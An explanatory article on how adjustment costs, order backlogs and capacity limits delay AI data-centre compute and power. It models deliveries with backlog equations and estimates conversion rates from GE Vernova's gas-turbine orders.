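# How adjustment costs and order backlogs delay AI compute and power capacity

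## What lies between a financed order and a running data centre

An AI data centre houses accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) on which companies train and run AI models, along with the servers, cooling plant and electrical equipment that the chips need. A site that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

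After a data centre is financed, factories still have to make the equipment, contractors have to finish the buildings, and a utility or an on-site plant has to supply power. Any of these steps can be delayed. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of the capacity due in 2026 could arrive late. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that grid constraints alone could delay about a fifth of the capacity planned worldwide by 2030. The two figures cover different years and different causes, and neither shows which capacity will be late or by how long.

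### What a gigawatt contains and what it costs

Developers and analysts use two measures of a site's power, and confusing them changes a forecast by 20 to 40 per cent. IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, including cooling and losses in the power supplies. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

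Epoch AI currently estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. The figure is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because cooling and other overheads use some of that power, leaving less for servers. A budget of $300 billion pays for about ten gigawatts of facility power. Mistakenly applying the $38 billion figure to facility power would give a forecast of fewer than eight.

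Epoch AI's estimate from November 2025, which still circulates, put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the rest. The drop to $38 billion probably reflects a change of measure from server power to IT power, not a fall in price. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times the power of the AI servers alone, and dividing the three older figures by 1.14 gives $39 billion, $26 billion and $12 billion, almost exactly the new ones. The cost per gigawatt of facility power was already close to $30 billion in 2025.

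The same formulas give a rough idea of what the money buys. At a peak PUE of 1.3, one gigawatt of facility power leaves about 770 megawatts for IT. For every watt an accelerator draws, the rest of the server and the shared equipment around it draw roughly another 0.74 watts. If each accelerator draws one kilowatt (a round number, for illustration), the site holds about 440,000 of them. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is about this size. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it needs $32 billion and enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

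These costs are for a typical site. Epoch AI uses the same dollars per watt for all chips and years, and it counts the capital a site needs by the time it opens. The owner may have paid much less by then, since some loans run for years afterwards. A developer who builds a power plant on the site will probably pay more. Epoch AI's separate model of annual costs for a one-gigawatt site assumes that all the power comes from the grid.

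### Three lines that run side by side

Take one gigawatt of facility power for which a developer has just secured the money. Work now proceeds along three lines.

Chip production starts in a fabrication plant, where a foundry such as TSMC forms the accelerator's circuits on silicon wafers. Memory makers meanwhile produce high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory on a common base, and server makers build these packages into racks with ordinary processors, networking and power supplies. A shortage at any of these steps delays the finished rack, so accelerators can be scarce even when wafers are plentiful. Installation takes less time; Epoch AI assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment.

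Supplying power to a data centre requires a plant that can generate the electricity, wires with room to carry it, and transformers that lower the voltage to a level the site can use. The developer asks for a connection, the grid operator studies how such a large load would affect the network, and the utility builds any reinforcement needed. This is often the slowest part of the project. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to construct, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. Buyers of large power transformers can wait up to four years, roughly twice as long as in 2021, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026). Some developers respond by generating their own power. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a site that opens on its own generators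 and connects to the grid only in the final stage.

Construction runs from land clearing through the shell and roof to the interior fit-out. Epoch AI dates much of this work from overhead images. Its analysts assume that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and they use a later date if the images show no cooling or power equipment by then. Among the sites in its 2025 data, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the low end was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. Large campuses open in stages, so part of the gigawatt may be in use long before the rest. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power for its operations, and others when its first computing cluster comes online.

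A data centre needs racks, a finished hall and power before it can open, so the slowest of the three sets the opening date. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) applies the same rule to a single gas plant in its cost model. A simple-cycle plant, the most basic kind, takes 40 months to permit, design, build and test. The developer waits for the longer of those 40 months and the turbine's delivery time plus the work that remains after it arrives. If that work takes a year, a turbine that arrives in month 20 leaves the opening at month 40, and paying for earlier delivery would gain nothing. A turbine that arrives in month 48 delays the opening to month 60, and each month cut from its delivery brings the opening forward by a month.

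Cost is a poor guide to which item will be ready last. Servers and networks take about two thirds of the capital, but a missing transformer, which accounts for a small part of the remaining third, can keep all of them from running.

### Why spending can double while compute does not

Capital expenditure is what a company pays in a year for equipment, buildings and land. Order flow is the capacity it orders in that year. A slot reservation, a paid place in a manufacturer's production schedule, does not count as an order until the buyer makes it firm. The backlog is the capacity that the company has ordered but suppliers have not yet delivered. Equipment delivered has reached the buyer but may not be installed yet. Delivered capacity, or capacity in use, is compute that operators have installed and powered and that can run work.

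A hypothetical company shows how large the gap between financed orders and running capacity can become. It pays $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, half when it orders and half on delivery. Its suppliers take two years to deliver, and it switches the equipment on in the year it arrives. The company has ordered one gigawatt a year for years, but in year 2 it orders three.

| Year | Orders (GW) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Equipment delivered (GW) | Backlog at year end (GW) | Capacity in use at year end (GW) |
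|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 60 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In year 2 capital expenditure doubles but capacity in use rises by a quarter, because the extra $30 billion consists entirely of first payments on equipment due in year 4. Even with instant delivery, capacity would not have doubled, because a year's spending only adds to the stock built up in earlier years. A second gigawatt that year would have taken the company from 4 to 6 gigawatts, a rise of half. If suppliers had doubled their prices, the company could have spent twice as much without gaining any additional capacity.

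Better chips make usable compute grow faster than power capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that compute per watt at the leading site grows by about 40 per cent a year. If the gigawatt that the company adds in year 2 delivers 40 per cent more compute per watt than its older four, usable compute grows by 35 per cent instead of 25. That is still far from double, but a forecaster who counts only gigawatts will underestimate the growth.

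### Costly speed and unavoidable waiting

Economists faced this problem long before AI data centres existed. By the middle of the twentieth century they could derive how much capital a firm would want at a given interest rate, but had no good account of how fast the firm would acquire it. As Girardi (2021) recounts in *The neoclassical theory of aggregate investment and its criticisms*, Trygve Haavelmo argued in 1960 that demand for a finite amount of new capital is compatible with any rate of investment from almost zero to infinity, unless one adds an assumption about speed. Dale Jorgenson's 1963 model added delivery lags: firms order everything they want at once, and the goods arrive over later periods. This gave a definite rate of investment, but the firms in the model plan as though delivery were instant and, on one reading, are surprised by each lag.

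Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz, also in 1963, treated the speed of expansion as the firm's own choice. A firm that expands quickly pays an adjustment cost on top of what the same capacity would cost if the firm added it slowly. Robert Lucas in 1967 and John Gould in 1968 built this into the theory of the firm, and Khan and Thomas survey the work that followed in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008). The standard version makes the cost convex, so each further increase in speed costs more than the one before. The textbook chapter *Fixed Capital Investment and Tobin's Q* gives the example of a firm that builds a plant in a month instead of a year. If the extra cost rises with the square of the pace, for instance, a firm that doubles its pace pays four times the extra cost for twice the capacity, so it has good reason to spread the work out.

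Fumio Hayashi made the theory easier to test in 1982. Under convex adjustment costs, a firm's investment depends on the value of one more unit of installed capital divided by its replacement cost, a ratio known as Tobin's q. Nobody can observe that ratio for the next unit, but Hayashi worked out the conditions under which it equals the firm's average ratio, which an outsider can in principle calculate from the firm's market value.

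Models with convex adjustment costs describe individual plants poorly. Plants tend to receive investment in bursts, as they would if every expansion carried a fixed cost, and Girardi sees a consensus that models with fixed costs match firm-level data better. Economists still disagree on whether these bursts average out across a whole economy. They may average out less in AI than elsewhere, because a few sites hold much of the capacity. Thirteen American sites accounted for around 15 per cent of the world's delivered AI compute in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a delay at one of them noticeably affects the total.

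The idea that capital simply takes time is older. According to Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, William Stanley Jevons discussed it in 1871, and Michał Kalecki linked it to fluctuations in the whole economy in 1935. In Kalecki's version, an investment yields nothing for a fixed gestation period and then immediately becomes fully productive. A burst of orders therefore becomes a burst of capacity one gestation period later, as in year 4 of the table. Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, added construction lasting several periods to a model of economic growth and fitted it to quarterly data for the post-war United States. They found the fit surprisingly good for such a simple model. Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, returned to the lags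 in that model and drew attention to the planning that precedes construction.

Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time-To-Build*, gathered construction times for a sample of companies from newspapers and trade journals, and found that a new plant took about two years on average in most industries. Construction time did not vary with the business cycle and generally varied little with the size of the project. Only nine per cent of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects. Two years is a sensible starting estimate for constructing a data centre's building. It is a weaker guide to how long the power supply will take, because many developers now queue for the same transformers and grid connections.

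A firm facing adjustment costs can get its capacity sooner if it pays enough. With time to build, paying more buys additional capacity but does not shorten the wait. A forecaster who mistakes time to build for an adjustment cost will expect money to bring capacity forward and will date it too early, while one who makes the opposite mistake will date it too late.

Real projects mix the two. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) uses data on individual projects in India to study how time to build responds to what firms do, and treats it as partly the firm's choice. The spread from 1 to 3.6 years among gigawatt sites suggests that data-centre developers have some choice too. However, the industry as a whole often cannot shorten its waits the way a single developer can. A developer that outbids a rival for a transformer shortens its own wait but lengthens the rival's, because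 the factory ships the same number of transformers that year.

### What a forecaster has to estimate

To get from financed orders to delivered capacity, a forecaster needs the following, in this order:

1. The order flow, in gigawatts of facility power per year, counting only firm orders with money behind them.
2. The backlog for each main type of equipment, and its conversion rate μ, the share of that backlog that suppliers deliver in a year.
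3. The ramp limit of chip, packaging and memory makers, meaning the fastest rate at which they can raise output.
4. The share of data-centre projects that developers finish, and the time from the start of each project to its first power and then to its full capacity.
5. The adjustment cost of faster delivery, and how steeply it climbs as buyers ask for more speed.
6. The date on which the slowest of the three lines finishes at each site, plus the time for installation and testing.

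## Writing orders, backlog and deliveries as equations

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) connects money with computing capacity in a short system of equations that includes most of these quantities. The paper examines the conditions under which AI progress could run away in finite time, and it uses the equations to prove a theorem about long-run growth. The same equations can also be used to work out when deliveries will arrive. The paper suggests ways to estimate the terms but does not fit any of the equations to data.

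### From money to capacity

The system starts with a company's capital, K:

dK/dt = sΠ + F − κF − δK − χ

The left side is the change in capital per year. The company reinvests a share s of its operating profit Π and raises external finance F at a cost of κ per dollar. Its existing capital loses a fraction δ of its value each year, and it spends χ on operations and compliance. A cap on borrowing keeps F below a fixed multiple of K. The equation includes the cost of finance only once, when the money arrives, and has no term for repaying loans, so it overstates the later resources of a company that borrows heavily.

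Capital pays for orders, orders join a backlog, and the backlog turns into capacity:

dq/dt = ι − μq

dC/dt = μq − s(C) − Γ(dC/dt)

Two further conditions limit how much the company can order:

p = p₀(1 + βQ^η)

Σ pι ≤ φK

Jafari and colleagues write a backlog equation and a capacity equation for each of three resources: compute, energy and data. The sum in the last line runs over all three. A forecaster can just as well write a pair for each type of equipment. With capacity in gigawatts and time in years, the symbols have these meanings:

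| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| q | Backlog (unrelated to Tobin's q) | GW |
| ι | The company's order flow | GW per year |
| μ | Conversion rate | per year |
| C | Delivered capacity | GW |
| s(C) | Losses from the existing stock, such as retired equipment (unrelated to the s in the capital equation) | GW per year |
| Γ | Adjustment cost, a convex function of the speed of growth dC/dt | GW per year |
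| p | Price that suppliers charge | $bn per GW |
| p₀ | Price when total orders are close to zero | $bn per GW |
| Q | Orders from all buyers together | GW per year |
| β, η | How strongly, and with what curvature, the price rises with Q | |
| φ | Capital that the company may spend on orders each year, as a share of K | per year |

The price equation is a supply curve. A small buyer can treat the price as given, because its own orders barely move Q. For the whole industry, ι and Q are the same, so part of any extra spending goes into higher prices. Suppose that p₀ is $30 billion, η is 1 and β is 0.1, so that each gigawatt of yearly orders adds $3 billion to the price of every gigawatt. An industry budget of $300 billion then buys 6.2 gigawatts at $48.5 billion each, rather than the ten it would buy at a constant $30 billion. Doubling the budget to $600 billion buys ten gigawatts at $60 billion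 each, so orders rise by only 62 per cent.

Part of the backlog equation is bookkeeping. *Supply Chain Disruptions, Time to Build, and the Business Cycle* (Meier, 2020) applies the same identity to American equipment makers, calculating the next backlog as the current one minus shipments plus new orders net of cancellations. Jafari and colleagues have no separate term for cancellations, so a forecaster has to subtract them from ι beforehand. They also assume that suppliers deliver the same fraction μ of the backlog whatever its size, and most of what follows depends on whether that is true.

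### Deliveries when orders are steady and when they grow

If a company has ordered at the same rate for years, its backlog q no longer changes, so dq/dt is zero and deliveries μq equal orders ι. The backlog is therefore ι/μ. At the current delivery rate, suppliers need 1/μ years to work through it, which is also the average wait for a new order. With μ = 0.5, the average wait is two years.

Individual waits vary widely around that average. If every unit in the backlog has the same chance of delivery at any moment, the share of an order still outstanding after t years is e^(−μt). With μ = 0.5, suppliers deliver 39 per cent of an order in the first year and half of it within 17 months, but 14 per cent takes more than four years. The first-year share is 39 per cent rather than half because μ applies at each moment to the remaining backlog, which shrinks as suppliers ship. A supplier that stopped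 taking orders would likewise ship 39 per cent of its whole backlog in the next year.

Now let orders grow at a steady rate g. After a while the backlog grows at the same rate, so dq/dt equals gq. Putting that into the backlog equation gives gq = ι − μq, and hence q = ι/(μ + g). Deliveries are μ times this backlog:

deliveries = ι × μ/(μ + g)

If orders double every year, g is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. With μ = 0.5, deliveries are 0.5/1.193, or 42 per cent of current orders. Much of what arrives was ordered in earlier years, when orders were smaller, so this is not the share of this year's orders that buyers receive this year. The backlog grows by the difference between orders and deliveries, which is 58 per cent of current orders.

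The ratio takes time to settle at 42 per cent. Suppose orders have been level and then begin to double every year. Deliveries equal orders at first, but are only 60 per cent of orders after one year and 47 per cent after two. Applying the 42 per cent from the start of a boom will underestimate deliveries.

With a fixed lead time of L years, as in Kalecki's model, deliveries today equal the orders placed L years ago, which were e^(−gL) times today's orders. If orders double every year and the lead time is two years, deliveries are 25 per cent of current orders, compared with 42 per cent under a constant conversion rate with the same average wait. On orders of 20 gigawatts a year, the forecasts are 5 and 8.4 gigawatts of deliveries a year, respectively.

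The gap arises because waits vary. Deliveries at any moment include some recent orders that arrived early and some older orders that arrived late. In a boom, recent orders are larger, so the early arrivals add more to deliveries than the late ones subtract. In general, the ratio of deliveries to orders is the average of e^(−gT) over all the waits T. Epidemiologists use the same average to calculate how many people each patient infects from an epidemic's growth rate. *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* gives the formula for several delay distributions.

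For a given average wait, a fixed lead time gives the lowest possible ratio of deliveries to orders. The ratio can also be higher than the 42 per cent. If half of all orders were delivered immediately and the other half after four years, the average wait would still be two years, but deliveries would be 53 per cent of orders. Something like this can happen when favoured customers hold reserved production slots and everyone else queues behind them.

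### Several stages in a row

Most equipment fits neither extreme. A rack cannot arrive the day after the order, as some would under a constant conversion rate, and few suppliers hit the same lead time for every customer. A more realistic model sends each order through several stages, each with its own backlog and conversion rate r:

dq₁/dt = ι − rq₁

dq₂/dt = rq₁ − rq₂

and so on, with the last stage delivering to the buyer. Mathematicians call this the linear chain trick. As *Generalizations of the 'Linear Chain Trick'* (2018) explains, the wait in each stage follows the same exponential pattern as before, and the total wait is the sum of these separate waits. A very short total requires luck at every stage and a very long one requires bad luck at every stage, so the total varies less, relative to its average, than each part does. For k equal stages the average wait is k/r, and the standard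 deviation is 1/√k of that average, according to *Time Is Of The Essence* (2020). Economists have applied the method to Kalecki's problem too: *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) replaces his single average lag with a spread of completion times and turns the result into a chain of stages.

When orders grow steadily, each stage passes on r/(r + g) of what enters it, so the ratio for the whole chain is (r/(r + g))^k. Keeping the average wait at 1/μ requires r = kμ. The table shows the results for an average wait of two years and orders that double every year.

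| Number of equal stages | Deliveries as a share of current orders | Period in which the middle 80 per cent of an order arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant conversion rate) | 42% | 0.2 to 4.6 years |
| 2 | 35% | 0.5 to 3.9 years |
| 4 | 30% | 0.9 to 3.3 years |
| 10 | 27% | 1.2 to 2.8 years |
| No spread (fixed lead time) | 25% | exactly 2 years |

The number of stages in the model sets the spread of delivery times and need not match the number of steps in a factory. A forecaster can choose it from delivery records by dividing the average wait by its standard deviation and squaring the result. If deliveries take two years on average with a standard deviation of one year, four stages fit, and deliveries should run at 30 per cent of orders. Most of the fall from 42 per cent comes with the first few stages, so a rough estimate of the spread is enough.

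Stages can also differ in length. A stage of 18 months followed by one of six months gives 36 per cent, slightly more than two equal stages give, because the long stage dominates. A queue that lasts a year on average, followed by exactly a year of manufacturing, gives 30 per cent. This last version suits made-to-order equipment well, because time in the queue varies much more than manufacturing time.

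All this applies to steps that follow one another. Chips, buildings and power supplies progress at the same time, so multiplying their three ratios would count much of the same waiting time three times.

### Choosing a rate, a lead time or a limit

None of these models has a factory in it. If the backlog doubles, a constant conversion rate implies that deliveries double as well, with no limit. Planners inside factories have met the same difficulty. Seiringer, Altendorfer and Uzsoy (2025), in *Release Date Optimization in MRP Using Clearing Functions*, describe several rules that relate a factory's output to the work waiting for it. In one, which Graves proposed in 1986, output is a constant proportion of the workload. This assumes that managers hold the lead time constant however busy the factory is, and at high workloads it can predict more output than the factory is able to produce. The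 remedy is a ceiling:

deliveries = the smaller of μq and M

where M is the most that suppliers can ship in a year. M can grow, but no faster than the suppliers' ramp limit allows.

Suppose M is 5 gigawatts a year and μ is 0.5. The ceiling takes effect once the backlog passes 10 gigawatts. At a backlog of 20 gigawatts, a constant conversion rate would give deliveries of 10 gigawatts a year, twice what the factories can ship. A buyer who joins the end of the queue therefore waits four years instead of two. If orders continue at 8 gigawatts a year, each year the backlog grows by 3 gigawatts and the wait lengthens by about seven months. Deliveries then have no settled ratio to orders. If orders double every year while M grows by 30 per cent a year, the ratio falls by 35 per cent a year.

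Real factories slow down before they are full because jobs get in one another's way, so when μq is close to M, actual output will fall below both. Seiringer and colleagues report that most planning models of this type therefore use a curve that flattens gradually.

The choice of model depends on what is being forecast. A fixed lead time suits a single item with a contractual delivery date, or a type of project whose duration hardly depends on how busy the industry is. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (Aid, Federico and colleagues, 2014) uses fixed lead times for power plants, with about one year for a small wind farm, three for a gas turbine and eight to ten for a nuclear plant. In this model, the capacity that will exist one lead time from now equals installed capacity plus everything under construction, minus retirements. A forecaster can calculate it without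 predicting future orders, because they will arrive too late to change it.

A constant conversion rate is better for a large pool of orders with scattered delivery dates, placed with suppliers who expand in step with demand. It also suits projects that finish at unpredictable times. In Meier's model, each outstanding order has a given probability of delivery in each period, which is equivalent. *AI for AI* (2026) treats new power plants for data centres similarly. The owner can pay to make completions more frequent but cannot fix the date of any one, because permits or supply chains may delay it.

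The ceiling on deliveries applies where a few factories already run at full output. Delivery records can show which case applies. If deliveries grow with the backlog and the wait stays roughly the same, a constant rate is reasonable. If deliveries repeat the pattern of orders from two years before, the lead time is fixed. Flat deliveries and a lengthening wait point to a ceiling.

A wrong assumption about lead times causes the largest forecast errors when orders change direction. Suppose the true lead time is fixed at two years, orders have doubled every year to reach 8 gigawatts a year, and buyers then stop ordering. Suppliers will deliver 2.9 gigawatts in the next year and 5.8 in the year after, as the largest orders of the boom come due. A forecaster who assumes μ = 0.5 will have overestimated deliveries during the boom, but will now expect only 2.6 gigawatts and then 1.6. If delivery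 times actually vary, a forecaster who assumes a fixed two-year lead time will expect none of a new surge of orders to arrive for two years, and then all of it at once.

A forecast that ignores a ceiling is too high in the boom, by more each year, and too low afterwards. In the example with M at 5 gigawatts, if orders fall to 2 gigawatts a year when the backlog is 20 gigawatts, the factories stay full for more than three years while they work down the excess. The opposite error is to use M as the forecast even when the backlog is too small to fill the factories, or to hold M constant while suppliers are building new production lines.

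A forecaster can partly guard against choosing the wrong model by calculating μ as current deliveries divided by the current backlog, instead of taking it from a quoted lead time. If the backlog grows at the same rate as orders, μ/(μ + g) then gives the right ratio of deliveries to orders under any of these models, because the formula follows from the bookkeeping alone. For instance, if orders double every year and the lead time is fixed at two years, the backlog is 4.3 times annual deliveries, so μ is 0.23 and the formula correctly gives 25 per cent. But 4.3 years is more than double the true wait, and the method stops working when growth changes. If orders level off, deliveries catch up with them within two years, but a forecaster still using μ = 0.23 will expect deliveries to reach only 53 per cent of orders by then.

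A model of a multi-stage chain needs a separate capacity limit for each stage that can fill up. In *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Effects of Capacity Limitations*, Ewaldt simulated a production line with three stations in a row, each able to process 25 units an hour. The production plan called for 30 units an hour for three working weeks and then dropped to 8. When Ewaldt modelled the stations separately, the line finished 3,980 units by the end, as many as it would have finished without limits, because the stations caught up after demand fell. When he replaced them with a single three-stage delay and applied the limit to its output, the line finished only 3,471. The formula capped each hour's output at 25 but did not carry the excess forward, so about 500 units disappeared from the count. A spreadsheet that caps deliveries without returning the excess to the backlog will lose units in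 the same way.

### Where the adjustment cost belongs

Jafari and colleagues' own capacity equation has a leak of this kind. It subtracts the adjustment cost Γ, in gigawatts per year, from capacity, whereas in standard investment theory the firm pays that cost in money. In *Fixed Capital Investment and Tobin's Q*, capital grows only by investment minus depreciation, and the installation cost reduces the output the firm can sell, so a firm that expands quickly earns less that year but still ends up with every machine it bought.

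The difference can be large. Suppose Γ is a quarter of the square of the growth rate in gigawatts a year, and zero when capacity is not growing. If deliveries net of losses are 3 gigawatts a year, capacity grows by 2, because 2 plus a quarter of 2² is 3. The remaining gigawatt leaves the backlog but never joins the stock. At net deliveries of 8 gigawatts a year, capacity grows by 4 and half of the equipment is lost. Rushing may well leave racks in a warehouse or force a crew to redo its work, but most of those racks will run eventually. A forecaster should keep them in the backlog until they do, and permanently subtract only the equipment that rushing ruins.

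The speed of growth also stands on both sides of the equation, since Γ depends on dC/dt and dC/dt depends on Γ. This is awkward but not circular. Moving Γ to the left gives

dC/dt + Γ(dC/dt) = μq − s(C)

and because Γ never falls as growth speeds up, exactly one speed satisfies the equation. A simulation has to solve for that speed at every step. Plugging in the previous guess and repeating can fail badly. With net deliveries of 8 gigawatts a year and a first guess of zero, the calculation jumps to growth of 8, then to shrinkage of 8, then back again, and never finds the answer of 4.

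Jafari and colleagues propose estimating Γ by regressing the realised growth of capacity on backlogs. In their equation, an extra gigawatt of backlog adds less to growth the faster capacity is already growing, so the curve flattens, and the amount of flattening gives Γ. In the example above, the slope is μ when capacity is not growing and half of μ when it grows by 2 gigawatts a year. However, a ceiling on factory output also flattens the curve, so a regression on quantities alone cannot distinguish suppliers who would go faster for more money from those who cannot go faster at any price. To distinguish them, a forecaster needs to know what buyers paid for faster delivery and whether they got it.

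Moving the adjustment cost into the budget and adding the ceiling gives a system that loses no equipment:

D = the smaller of μq and M

dq/dt = ι − D

dC/dt = D − s(C)

Σ pι + A ≤ φK

D is deliveries and A is the adjustment cost in dollars per year. Haste now reduces capacity only indirectly, because money spent on speed can't be spent on orders. The shortfall appears after the missing orders would have arrived.

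## Measuring how fast equipment backlogs become deliveries

The backlog equation needs μ, the share of the backlog that factories deliver in a year, and M, the most they can ship. A forecaster can estimate both from listed manufacturers' quarterly reports. Gas turbines are the easiest to start with because GE Vernova, formed in 2024 from General Electric's energy businesses, reports its turbine contracts in gigawatts. It reports its grid equipment mostly in dollars, which makes it harder to estimate when transformers and switchgear will be delivered.

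### Firm orders and reserved slots

On its July 2026 earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract at the end of June, up from 100 three months earlier. Of the 116 gigawatts, 53 were firm orders and 63 were slot reservations. GE Vernova uses "backlog" only for the firm orders, but much of the trade press, including *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), uses it for the total.

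GE Vernova turns a reservation into an order only when the customer has secured what it needs to finish the power plant, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. A customer with plenty of money may therefore hold a reservation for a long time if it can't find a contractor.

In the second quarter the company signed 20 gigawatts of new contracts and shipped 3. Customers also converted 10 gigawatts of existing reservations into orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Firm orders rose from 44 to 53 gigawatts after the 3 gigawatts of shipments, so new orders must have totaled 12 gigawatts. Ten of these were conversions, which leaves about 2 gigawatts that buyers ordered without reserving first. The order flow for the backlog equation was therefore 12 gigawatts in the quarter, or 48 a year, rather than the 20 the company signed. A forecaster who adds signings to conversions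 will count the same turbines twice, once when the buyer reserves them and again when it orders them. As a rough check, customers ordered 113 turbines and the company shipped 29, about the same four-to-one ratio as 12 gigawatts to 3.

Buyers make down payments on both kinds of contract. These payments were the main reason working capital added $6.4 billion to GE Vernova's cash in the second quarter, though the figure also includes money from grid-equipment orders. The company did not report the payments for orders and reservations separately or give the terms for buyers who withdraw. A developer or lender with the contract can check how much of the deposit is refundable, whether the buyer may sell its slot, and the deadline for placing the order.

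Anyone who cannot see the contract has to judge reservations by how many become orders. Customers had 56 gigawatts reserved at the start of the second quarter of 2026 and converted 10 of them, or 18 per cent, into orders during the quarter. A year earlier they converted 3 of 21, or 14 per cent, according to the company's call for that quarter, *Earnings call transcript* (2025). At 10 gigawatts a quarter, the 63 gigawatts now reserved would take about a year and a half to become orders.

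Few buyers seem to be withdrawing. Reservations started at 56 gigawatts, 10 of which became orders, and buyers added about 18 gigawatts of new ones. That would leave 64 gigawatts if nobody withdrew. The reported figure is 63, and rounding can explain the difference. But even weakly committed buyers have a reason to keep their slots during a boom, because a buyer who gives one up goes to the back of a long queue. If a quarter of the reservations lapsed, the amount under contract would fall from 116 to 100 gigawatts.

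### Two conversion rates from one order book

GE Vernova's second-quarter shipments come to 12 gigawatts at an annual rate. Divided by the 116 gigawatts under contract, that is a conversion rate of 0.10 a year. The company planned to produce at a rate of 20 gigawatts a year from the third quarter, which gives a conversion rate of 0.17. At that pace, the factories would need 5.8 years to clear everything under contract.

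For the 53 gigawatts of firm orders alone, which are the backlog in the strict sense, the same two calculations give conversion rates of 0.23 and 0.38. These rates can be used to forecast deliveries from existing orders, provided that reservation holders have not taken the earlier slots. A new buyer also waits behind the reservations, so its wait depends on the total of firm orders and reservations.

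The gap between 0.10 and 0.17 exists mainly because the second quarter was the last before the company's Greenville factory expansion took effect. Scott Strazik, the chief executive, said output would rise from about three gigawatts a quarter to five. A single quarter is also a short period to measure, and shipping a few large turbines a week earlier or later could have changed the total noticeably. Sixteen of the 29 turbines shipped were aeroderivatives, which are smaller machines based on aircraft engines. Rounding adds some uncertainty too, because a reported 3 gigawatts could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, which puts the lower rate between 0.09 and 0.12.

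The third quarter went roughly to plan. In its October results, GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 gigawatts under contract at the end of September and raised its year-end forecast from 125 gigawatts to at least 130. The company signed 52 gigawatts of new agreements in the first nine months, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report. It signed 21 in the first quarter and 20 in the second, which leaves about 11 for the third. Adding those 11 to the 116 gigawatts under contract at the end of June gives 127, so about 5 gigawatts must have left the total during the quarter. If all of that was shipments, the company shipped at the promised rate of 20 gigawatts a year, and the conversion rate was 0.16.

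This subtraction counts a cancelled contract as a shipped turbine, so it can overstate deliveries. Over a single quarter, it is also sensitive to rounding. Over nine months, the same method gives 13 gigawatts shipped, or about 17 a year, and a rate of 0.14. The nine-month average measures past performance better than either quarter alone, but it understates what the enlarged factory can now produce.

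A buyer ordering today can best estimate the wait from planned output, including its growth. GE Vernova intends to produce 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If it keeps to this plan and stays at 24 in 2029, the 122 gigawatts under contract at the end of September would take 4.9 years to ship, until August 2031, instead of the 6.1 years they would take at a constant 20 gigawatts a year. If the total reaches 130 gigawatts at the end of 2026, the last of it would ship around the start of 2032. In July the company expected that by the end of the year it would have sold most of its output through 2030 and more than half of its output for 2031, so a new buyer may still find a slot in 2031, slightly earlier than this estimate.

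Only earlier orders can delay a turbine ordered in 2023, so neither 0.10 nor 0.17 is the right rate for it. GE Vernova had 29 gigawatts of firm orders at the start of April 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had shipped about 23 gigawatts, not counting the last quarter of 2025. If turbines ship in the order they were bought, one ordered in 2023 has either shipped or is among the last 6 gigawatts of those orders, which is less than four months of output at the current rate. A forecaster who applied the 5.8-year figure in mid-2026 would have expected the turbine to arrive in 2032. But some customers ask for late delivery, and the date in their contract overrides any such calculation.

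A queue of numbered production slots behaves more like the model with a ceiling than the one with a constant conversion rate. At 20 gigawatts a year, a contract in the middle of the 116 gigawatts waits about 2.9 years.

### Why the rate falls in a boom

Earlier reports from GE Vernova show how much the conversion rate can vary. Customers signed contracts for 12 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova 2025, the company's December investor update), and the total under contract then stood at 62 gigawatts (GE Vernova 2026, a collection of its results). The early 2026 figures come from MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Asterisks mark amounts calculated by subtracting reported totals.

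| Quarter | Newly signed (GW) | Shipped (GW) | Under contract at end (GW) | Conversion rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 9 | 5 | 55 | 0.36 |
| July–September 2025 | 12 | 5* | 62 | 0.32 |
| January–March 2026 | 21 | 4* | 100 | 0.16 |
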